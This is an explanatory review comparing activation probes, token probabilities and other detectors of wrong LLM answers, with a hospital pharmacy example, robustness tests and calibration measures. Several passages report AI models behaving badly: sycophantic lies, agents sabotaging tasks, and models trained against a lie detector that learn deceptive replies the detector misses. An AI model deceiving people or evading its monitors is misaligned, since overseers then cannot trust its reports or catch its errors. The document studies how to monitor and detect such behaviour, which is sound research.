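| Detector | What it uses | What follows if it matches the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the writer | Activations of the model that wrote the answer | (the standard for the others) |
| Best output-side signal | Token probabilities, repeated samples or the model's own verdict | The probe's main advantage is cost or speed |
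| Text classifier | The words of the question and answer | The information was visible in the text |
| Probe on another model | Activations of a second model as it reads the text | The information doesn't depend on the writer's internal state |

The second model is included because a simple text classifier can fail when the task requires understanding the text. Counting words won't reveal that a summary contradicts its source, but a language model given both may represent the contradiction.

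The comparison is fair only if every detector gets similar training, but researchers often compare a probe trained on labelled answers with raw token probabilities. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested both kinds of detector on HaluBench, a set of questions and answers from several fields. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.56, and the paper's probe scored 0.91. A classifier trained on simple statistics of the same token probabilities, such as their minimum and slope, reached 0.76, closing more than half the gap without using activations.

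### Benchmarks that give away the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks, using Llama-3.3-70B as the main model. They report that in four of the benchmarks, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. A detector can then succeed by using differences in their wording. For example, if people wrote the correct answers as short phrases and ChatGPT wrote the false ones as full sentences, length alone would separate them.

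A control that compares only the words of the two answers, without using the model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the most popular benchmarks. The paper's own probe, which tracks how activations change between upper layers, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers instead, the probe's score fell to 0.62.

That drop is better evidence than the control's score. The control is useful as a warning about a benchmark, but nobody could deploy it as a detector, because it needs a reference answer, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new question. Its published formula also gives only one similarity score for each pair of answers, so it's unclear how the control identifies the false answer.

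Probes did better than output-side signals on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe and a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier both scored about 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the text control, 0.60 for the model's own verdict and 0.54 for agreement between ten samples. The probes averaged about 0.88 across twelve models. This is good evidence that probes can beat common output-side signals. However, the text control relies on matching words, which is a crude way to read, so the result doesn't show that a better reader would have missed the same errors.

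Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that every method is near chance on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. Their results table contradicts this, listing 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary between samples. Their probes had only 400 labelled examples to train on, and one used 49,164 numbers per example. Other researchers did far better on the same benchmark with 15,090 examples, without using the activations of the models that wrote the answers.

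### Another model's activations

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a second model, the "observer", read the documents, the question and the finished answer without writing anything. They averaged the observer's activations over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, compressed the result to 512 numbers and trained a linear probe on them to predict whether the answer contained anything the documents didn't support. At the pharmacy, this would be like giving the assistant a drug's reference sheet and having another model check its answer against the sheet.

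The 2,700 test answers came from six models, including GPT-4, whose activations are not available to outsiders. A single probe covered all six, and its AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. LettuceDetect, a classifier that reads the text and marks unsupported passages, had an AUROC of 0.864. Averaging the probe's scores with LettuceDetect's gave an AUROC of 0.924. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

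Some of the 0.894 comes from pooling the six models' answers. Their rates of unsupported answers ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a probe could score higher by recognising the weaker models' style. When each model's answers were scored separately, the average was 0.857, and the score for GPT-4 was 0.811.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported. The probability the observer gave to "yes" had an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe's on the same observer. They used a single untuned prompt, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

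This result weakens the original argument for internal readouts. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did much better than the model's own replies, which suggested that the model had knowledge it wasn't reporting. But an observer shows a similar gap for answers it didn't write, so the gap may only mean that asking a model a question is a poor way to extract what it has computed.

The experiment can't show that writers have no private information. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a probe on a writer's own activations under the same conditions, so their results don't show whether such a probe would have scored 0.89 or 0.95. They list earlier results from such probes on RAGTruth, mostly between 0.80 and 0.86, but those studies used different subsets of answers.

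Private information can also add little in their task, because the documents contain all the evidence. When the nurse asks for a dose and the prompt has no reference sheet, it may matter whether this particular assistant ever learned the dose. An observer that learned different things could be misled. But to check an answer against a document, the hospital could run an observer itself, without its vendor's cooperation.

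O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, probed a separate model in this way a year before Rathmayr and colleagues, who say they know of no earlier work that does so. One test in that paper used short stories whose last sentence contradicts something earlier, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The probe scored 0.75 on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, while a measure of word overlap scored 0.66. The probe reached 0.99 on news summaries, but GPT-4.1 had written the false sentences there on request, and O'Neill and colleagues warn that the probe may have learned to recognise artefacts of that process.

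On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu also appear to have probed models while they processed answers written by other models. The benchmark's labelled answers come from six older models, none of which is among the twelve they tested.

### Guessing what another model knows

An outsider can sometimes infer whether a model could have answered a question correctly, even when its reply gives no clue. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested this after competing in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. Its researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They then paired every question with the same reply, an apology and a claim not to know the answer. That claim is false for the 60 questions Gemma could answer and true for the other 60.

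Three other language models, used as judges, still separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly was simpler and worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the questions one can answer are a good guide to the questions another can answer. When one of the two models couldn't answer a question, the other also failed about 96% of the time.

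A probe on Gemma's own activations would have to score above 0.82 on these conversations to show that it had found private information. The shortcut should fail when a model has been trained on unusual information. For example, if a manufacturer has trained the pharmacy's assistant on confidential trial results, a general-purpose model can't infer what the assistant is concealing.

The contest also gives a rough measure of how much access to internals helps. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use Qwen 3.5 9B as a judge. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's activations and token probabilities. EleutherAI's best AUROC was 0.926 without this access and 0.945 with it. The team that overtook it on the last day scored roughly 0.95 and 0.97. Access to internals improved AUROC by about 0.02 for both teams.

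Much of EleutherAI's gain may have come from output probabilities rather than activations. The main addition was to show the suspect model its own conversation, ask whether its last reply was honest, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A hospital could do this with any vendor that reveals token probabilities. EleutherAI used an activation probe only when the conversation involved software tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check.

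The gain looks larger in balanced accuracy, which rose from 0.832 to 0.890, although a better threshold could explain part of the rise. All these scores also come from the validation data that teams had been tuning against for a month.

EleutherAI suspects that the contest favoured judges because most of the lies were factual claims that a judge could check. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that monitors without access to internals have structural limitations and internal representations are a more promising route. This may well be true of models that lie carefully, but current tests can hardly confirm it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, the conference version of their paper, that the deception in their tests is generally obvious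 from the full transcript, so detecting it doesn't show that a detector has information that the transcript lacks.

### Probes against token probabilities

For detecting ordinary factual errors, the alternative to a probe that takes the least compute is the model's own token probabilities. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 500 trivia questions, using seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Output confidence is the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for length. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

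| Model | Parameters | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence outperformed the probes on every model with at least 410 million parameters, and its lead was largest on the two biggest models, at 0.101 and 0.081. The paper's text gives these gaps as 0.157 and 0.087, which doesn't match its table. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probes, because they used activations from just before the answer and from its first few tokens, while confidence used the whole answer. The probes also had a small training set of 500 questions.

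Hussain and Kantarcioglu got the opposite result on TruthfulQA, the collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe scored 0.75, while average token probability scored 0.51. The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Low confidence is a good warning when a model guesses at trivia, but not when it repeats a popular myth. The method that measures variation between samples ranked TruthfulQA answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.27, because the model was more consistent about the myths.

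Roy and colleagues also tried to use their probes' directions to correct wrong answers. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations of right and wrong answers, added it to the activation just before the answer began, and let the model continue. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, and none of the 42 combinations corrected any wrong answers.

One reason is that the direction only separates right answers from wrong ones. Pushing the pharmacy assistant's activation towards the "right" group doesn't specify which of many possible doses is correct, and if the assistant never learned the dose, there may be nothing to recover. The direction may also track something that accompanies errors without causing them, such as how unfamiliar the question is. Roy and colleagues add that their intervention, at one layer and one token, may have been too limited.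 A rate of exactly zero is a little surprising, since even random disturbances might fix an occasional answer. It would help to know how often steering changed the answers at all.

O'Neill and colleagues had more success with steering, on a different task. They had Gemma-2-2B summarise news articles while they pushed its activations along their probe's direction. GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of summaries contained unsupported claims under the strongest push towards unsupported text. The rate was 35% under the strongest push the other way, but 84% of those summaries had become repetitive. On ordinary text, the probe also scored repetitive passages lowest, so its direction may partly separate copying from saying something new. Steering can reduce unsupported claims by making a summary repeat itself, without supplying any missing facts.

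### Combining signals that miss different errors

A probe can be worth adding to an output-side signal even when it detects errors less well on its own. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. On trivia questions, semantic entropy detected errors better for Llama 3.2 3B (AUROC 0.884 versus 0.813), while the probe did better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 versus 0.844). The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.34 to 0.54 across four models.

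Semantic entropy misses an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Many of Qwen's answers had zero entropy, some right and some wrong, and the score can't rank them. Suppose 600 of the pharmacy's answers have zero entropy and 48 of them are wrong. Any entropy threshold accepts all 600 or none, so the hospital can't get the error rate among accepted answers below 8%. If 30 of the errors are among the 100 of these answers with the highest probe scores, withholding those 100 leaves 18 errors in 500, or 3.6%.

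Phillips and colleagues found such a floor on biomedical questions with Ministral 8B. The entropy methods couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% while still letting the model answer a useful share of questions, but adding the probe lowered the floor. Across three sets of questions, combining the signals generally ranked answers better and brought the actual error rate closer to the target. The clearest exception was the hardest set, medical exam questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably bring the error rate closer to the target.

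The probe reads only the activations for the question, before the model answers. It therefore can't detect that 350 mg is wrong, but it can learn that this model tends to be confidently wrong about questions like the nurse's. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions might learn some of this too. So the improvement shows that the probe adds information beyond entropy, which is enough to justify using it, but not that this information is available only from the activations.

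### What a probe offers at equal accuracy

Even if a probe is no more accurate than the alternatives, it may be the only method a hospital has enough computing power to run on every answer. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as writing one. An observer model has to read the whole text again, which took Rathmayr and colleagues' models 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer. Applying the probe to the resulting activations took less than half a millisecond, and a probe on the assistant itself needs only that step. Token probabilities take equally little compute, so a probe has no advantage over them in this respect.

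A probe can also give a warning before the answer exists. The assistant could then look up the drug's reference sheet first, instead of writing a dose that someone has to retract. Early warnings are less accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B, Roy and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.630 before the first token, compared with 0.752 for confidence in the finished answer. The model computes probabilities for the first token at the same moment, and these might also give some warning, so Roy and colleagues go slightly too far when they argue that output-based methods can't provide one at this point.

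The remaining advantage of a probe is that it doesn't rely on what the model writes, which may leave out steps of its reasoning. This matters most where careful reading falls short. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, presents nine tasks on which GPT-5.2, reading another model's written reasoning, does poorly on unfamiliar data. Some involve predicting what that model will do next, and others involve detecting the effect of an intervention. The paper also gives results for probes and word-frequency classifiers, so anyone proposing a new readout can check whether it does more than pick up on the wording.

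## Whether a readout holds on new inputs and after it is put to use

The pharmacy tests its probe on answers similar to those it was trained on. After the launch, a children's ward may start using the assistant, nurses may type in shorthand, and the vendor may replace the model. Such changes can cause a distribution shift, which is any difference between a readout's training data and the data it is later used on. The hospital can also cause a shift by retrying rejected answers, as can the vendor by training the assistant to get better probe scores. Either will change which wrong answers reach the nurse.

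Some readouts have failed on new inputs. Gemini probes trained on short prompts missed most attacks in very long prompts, and Campos and colleagues' predictors of code verdicts fell to chance or below on a new benchmark. The new benchmark differs from the original in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the drop.

### Medical questions, one change at a time

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to vary one thing at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with one of its wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's abbreviated notes and casual internet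 writing. The resulting 4,000 texts cover the same 500 questions in every style, so a difference in results between styles should not come from a difference in medical content.

The researchers asked four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to say "yes" or "no" to whether the answer given to a question was medically correct. A linear probe read the activation at the last token of this prompt, before the model replied. The researchers trained the probe on 400 of the facts in textbook style and tested it on the other 100, where its AUROC averaged 0.775. They then changed the specialty, the style or the exam.

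| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection (to MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Exam collection (to MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

For the specialty test, they trained new probes on seven specialties and tested them on eight others. The small fall is encouraging for a hospital that opens the assistant to another ward, but the average AUROC across models and styles still varied by specialty, from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology.

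Clinical notes, the style nurses and doctors use, caused the largest fall in all four models. Training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three unfamiliar ones and lost at most 0.03 on textbook prose. The figure of 0.10 may understate the fall a little, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each style using that style's test answers, whereas a hospital would have to choose a layer in advance. Under their other rules for choosing a layer, the average fall was as large as 0.16.

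The worst result came from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, where the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.775 detects about 28% of wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If its AUROC falls by 0.21, to 0.565, it detects about 8%, compared with 5% for flagging answers at random.

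To find the cause of the fall, Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format and left the answers alone. The AUROC hardly moved (from 0.561 to 0.559), so format did not explain the fall. The effects of specialty and style were also too small to explain it, even added together. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how examiners wrote the wrong answers, which is plausible, though they didn't test it directly. If they are right, the pharmacy has a problem, because a probe trained on wrong answers written by examiners may not recognise the errors that the assistant makes on its own.

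Results were more encouraging in a small test of the same probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted on a forum and clinicians had answered. The AUROC was 0.695 and 0.680 on the two larger models, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller ones.

The comparison with output-side signals was less favourable to probes. The probe beat agreement between samples by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC and token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31, although the paper's introduction gives 0.06 to 0.11 for both. But it had little or no advantage over the probability of "yes" in the model's own reply, leading by 0.05 and 0.04 on the two smaller models and scoring within 0.01 of it on the two larger ones. On the larger models, the "yes" probability also lost less when the style changed. The probe uses the activation just before the model answers "yes" or "no", so both measures may largely reflect the same judgement.

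All of this evidence comes from small models and exam questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that all their falsehood probes scored far lower on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones, so the medical results may understate how well probes would work on the model a hospital would use. They may also overstate it, because the models judged answers supplied to them and the study did not test free-form answers, which can be partly right.

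### Detectors that had learned the task

In the medical study, much of the signal usually carried over to new questions. Some detectors, however, lose nearly all of their signal on new inputs. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) found one reason for this in the RAGTruth benchmark.

RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. For Llama 2 7B, annotators found hallucinations in about 86% of the data-to-prose answers, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska's team therefore tried a rule based only on the task, which labels every data-to-prose answer a hallucination and every other answer hallucination-free.

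| Detector | AUROC on all three tasks |
|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.712 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.704 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, by passage | 0.746 |

ReDeEP, one of the leading detectors at the time, measures how much the model draws on the supplied documents and how much on what it learned in training. On the data-to-prose answers alone, its token version scored 0.395, worse than chance. The shortcut is also easy to learn from the activations. A linear probe could identify the data-to-prose task perfectly, probably because the task's prompts contain data in a distinctive computer format. Any score pooled over the three tasks could partly reflect this shortcut.

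The detectors then failed on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, a linear probe scored 0.51 on SQuAD, ReDeEP 0.52, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier 0.55. The linear probe had scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole, but linear probes had scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. Part of the drop from 0.80 to 0.51 therefore comes from losing a shortcut that did not help find wrong answers.

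Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a naive rule of this kind and testing it on a dataset it wasn't trained on. They also suggest detecting narrower, well-defined failures, such as the model not knowing the person it has been asked about, instead of hallucinations in general. For the pharmacy, that would mean a probe for wrong doses only, tested separately on common and uncommon drugs.

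### The dispute over a truth direction

These results bear on an older dispute about whether a model has one internal direction that separates true statements from false ones on every subject. Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that it does, and found that a difference-of-means readout was enough to recover it. If such a direction exists, a probe that finds it should keep working on almost any new input.

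Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. It labelled 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of their negations. Scores so far below 50% suggest that the classifier had learned something like whether the words belong together, since "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" still mentions the earth, orbiting and the sun. After they added the original statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to between 53% and 60%. More recently, Mishra and colleagues found that their medical probes rejected correct statements that contained a negation.

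Later findings fall between these positions. According to Mishra and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which probes transfer among collections of trivia but not to specialised fields.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer the most convincing reconciliation. They propose that a model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. On Llama-3.3-70B, they trained probes on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in an ethical sense. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked on the others, but did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on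 sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. So when a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain a general signal that the training examples weren't varied enough to isolate.

Ying and colleagues could also predict which transfers would fail by comparing the probes' weights. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights, but it counts every direction equally, including those in which the activations barely vary. They weighted each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. Suppose an activation has two unrelated numbers, with a variance of 100 for one and 1 for the other. One probe has weights (1, 1) and another has (1, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0, so the probes look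 unrelated. The weighted version is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1)) / (100 + 1) = 0.98,

and the two probes will in fact rank most answers almost identically. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. A hospital can't use this as an early warning, however. It would need a second probe trained on the new kind of question, and with labels for that it could simply test the probe it has.

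Varied training data and larger models seem to help probes work on new inputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a broad set of falsehoods and applied them to agents that were sabotaging their tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a language-model monitor did. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the truth directions for plain affirmative statements and for statements in general become more similar as models become more capable. But in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth directions failed to transfer to harder tasks, although a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic transferred to factual questions with an AUROC of 0.96.

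### When the vendor updates the model

Updating a model changes its activations but not the weights of a probe already trained on them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how much this affects probes that detect harmful requests. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model made by training the base model on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

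The AUROC barely changed, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The change was between −0.011 and +0.027 on prompts like those used for training, and between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set.

This is partly because an activation can shift at right angles to the probe's weights w, however far, without changing the score. If the two groups of prompts formed round clouds of equal size and rotation were the only change, the probe would keep a share of their separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, it kept between 88% and 98%. Some of the rotation was apparently in directions that the probe ignores.

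The probes raised more false alarms on the reasoning models than on the base models. At the same default thresholds, they flagged 38% to 68% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 29% to 42%. Shire and Kim's updates produced the same pattern. Thresholds didn't carry over to new prompts either. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of unsafe prompts in one collection caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in another. After an update, a team may therefore be able to keep its probe, but it should reset the threshold on new examples.

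Probes for wrong answers may not survive a model update as well as probes for harmful requests. A request can be judged harmful from its text, which an update doesn't change, but whether the assistant's dose is wrong depends partly on what the assistant has learned, which an update often changes. If a probe learned to flag kidney patients because the old model was weak on them, it would keep flagging them after the vendor fixed the problem.

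The evidence on truth and error is mixed, and not all of it tests a fixed probe across model versions. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested how well linear probes detected hallucinations after light fine-tuning. Detection improved on one set of trivia questions, got worse on another, and varied by model on a third, while uncertainty measures taken from the output improved in almost every setting. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left probes effective in their own domain but weakened deception probes from other domains.

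The design of the probe can matter as much as the size of the update. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes partway through a model's training to predict its benchmark performance. One design's AUROC stayed at about 0.75 from an early version of the model to the last, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions.

Which tokens a probe reads may also affect whether it still works after a model update. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, mainly on judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In two models with intermediate versions available, Laubrock copied internal states from one version into another. From the middle layers onwards, copying the states at the tokens after the text transferred the change in the model's answers, but copying the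 states of the text itself did not. This suggests that a probe on the tokens of the nurse's question would survive an update better than one at the point where the assistant is about to answer, though the hospital would have to check this for its own model.

Laubrock also gives a reason not to rely entirely on the model's own "yes" or "no", even though it matched the probe in the medical study. Probes separated true and false statements with negations almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use that information in their answers until after post-training. Post-training made answers about who wrote a text worse on average. An update can therefore change the model's answers much more than it changes what a probe could find.

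### Retrying until an answer passes

The shifts described so far would happen even if no one used the probe, but others begin when the hospital acts on the score. Suppose the pharmacy system rejects any flagged answer and has the assistant try again, up to 16 times, until an answer passes. Suppose also that a wrong answer has only a 10% chance of getting past the readout.

If the assistant always gets a question wrong and its attempts are independent, the chance that all 16 wrong answers are caught is 0.9^16, or about 0.19. The system then accepts a wrong answer 81% of the time.

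| Attempts allowed | Chance of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 16 | 81% |

The damage is easy to miss in the overall figures, because most questions aren't like this. Suppose the assistant always gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the other 100 wrong, and the readout wrongly flags 5% of right answers and misses 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt per question, the system accepts 855 right answers and 10 wrong ones, an error rate of 1.2%. With up to 16 attempts, it accepts essentially all 900 right answers and about 81 wrong ones, an error rate of 8.3%. The readout is as accurate as before, and the system now answers nearly every question, which may look like an improvement.

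The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the attempts are independent. If the assistant repeats an answer word for word, it will usually get much the same score, and a readout that uses only the question gives the same score every time. In that extreme case, the chance of accepting a wrong answer stays at 10% however many attempts the system makes. Real systems will fall between 10% and 81%, and a team can measure the rate for its own system by running the complete loop on questions with known answers.

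Retrying is still reasonable when something has changed between attempts, such as when the system adds the drug's reference sheet to the prompt. Otherwise, it would be safer to call the pharmacist after one or two retries. To keep the overall chance of accepting a wrong answer at 10% across 16 independent attempts, the readout would have to catch 99.3% of wrong answers instead of 90%.

### Training on a readout's score

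A vendor could go further and train the assistant to produce answers that the probe scores as safe. Even if this training works as intended, it can make the probe unreliable as a monitor.

The earlier readout flagged 160 of the 200 bad outputs in 10,000 and missed 40. If training corrects 90% of the errors that the readout would have flagged and none of the others, 56 bad outputs remain, 16 that the readout flags and 40 that it misses. The assistant's error rate falls from 2% to 0.56%, but the readout's detection rate also falls, from 80% to 29%, and only about 3% of its flags are correct, down from 25%. An answer that passes is about as likely to be bad as before, because the same 40 errors still get through.

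That is the favourable case. The training signal rewards a low score whether or not the answer is right. If half of the 144 errors that disappeared had turned into errors that the readout misses, 112 would get through instead of 40, and the probe would still show a large improvement.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which outcome occurs. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on conversations in which the assistant could report an awkward fact or deny it. Simulated raters valued an undetected lie at 2 points, a truthful reply at 1 and a lie flagged by an activation-based detector at −1.

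If the detector catches a share d of lies, a lie told at random earns 2 − 3d on average, so it earns more than the truth only when d is below a third. At a detection rate of 70%, random lies earn −0.1 on average, so a model that kept lying would earn less than it would by telling the truth, unless it favoured lies that the detector missed.

Some of the models learned to give deceptive replies that the detector missed. When a model was trained on rewards for its own replies and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the final model's replies were deceptive, and nearly all of those passed the detector used in training. The same method produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough, or when training strongly pressured the model to stay close to an honest starting model. A method that learned only from stored pairs of replies kept deception below 25%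 at realistic detection rates. The paper recommends a detection rate above 90% on relevant data and a separate monitor that plays no part in training.

Cundy and Gleave computed the detector's scores from the original model's activations, not from those of the model being trained, so the trained model could pass the detector only by writing different text. The experiment shows that training can weaken the link between a score and honesty, but it does not show whether a model's own activations would stop revealing its lies.

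In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models directly on probes of the models' own activations. When the probe stayed fixed, its score improved but the unwanted behaviour largely remained. When the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed, the model became less harmful in one set of experiments and more honest in another. A new probe trained afterwards could still detect the property about as well as before. This is good evidence against a blanket rule against ever training on a readout. However, the experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and refitting the probe requires reliable labels, which are hard to get for deception.

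Models can be made to evade a probe, so good results on ordinary mistakes don't guarantee that the probe will work in those cases. A hospital should at least ask its vendor whether the assistant was trained on the same probe score the hospital receives, and whether anyone has refitted and retested the probe since that training.

It can also have the pharmacist check a random sample of answers that passed, but the sample has to be large. In the example above, about 0.4% of passed answers contain errors in the favourable outcome and about 1.2% in the unfavourable one. In a sample of 300, the pharmacist would find one error on average in the first case and three or four in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart from one round of checking.

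## When a score can be read as a probability

A probe can still rank answers well on a new ward even when its scores are no longer accurate as probabilities. The pharmacy's decision rule needs accurate probabilities because it compares the chance of an error with the cost of a check. Scores are calibrated if they match how often answers are right, so 90% of answers that score 0.9 should be right. Most research scores the chance that an answer is right, so the pharmacy's 0.31 chance of an error is given here as a 0.69 chance of being right.

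Suppose that acting on a right output gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 9. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, acting breaks even on average, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. But if only 70% of the outputs that score 0.9 are right, acting on them loses an average of 2 per output, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.

A gap of this size is realistic. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model trained to forecast news events. When the model's stated confidence was 0.93, its forecasts were right 70% of the time.

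### Measuring the gap

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between scores and outcomes. Researchers sort the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose 50 of 100 answers score 0.9 and the other 50 score 0.3. If 35 of the first group and 15 of the second are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

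The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

For the same 100 answers, the Brier score is 0.23. Changing every 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the ECE to 0 but the Brier score only to 0.21. The remaining 0.21 comes from uncertainty that relabelling can't remove, because right and wrong answers within each group have the same score.

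AUROC is the same before and after this change, so it reveals nothing about calibration.

### A calibrated score that says nothing

A score can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not help anyone decide which answers to trust. If a model gets half its answers right, a program that gives every answer a score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0, because all the scores fall in one bin, where the average score and the share of right answers are both 0.5.

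Subramani and colleagues use this case to argue for their decision-based measure, which they call EURO. For a threshold u,

EURO = [(1 − u) × right outputs trusted + u × wrong outputs rejected] / [(1 − u) × all right outputs + u × all wrong outputs].

A score gets 1 if it leads to the correct decision every time and 0 if it leads to the wrong decision every time. Averaging over all thresholds gives a single number. This table applies the measures to the paper's four imaginary estimators, for a model that is right half the time.

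| Score given to outputs | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Average EURO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 if right, 0.25 if wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Random, from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

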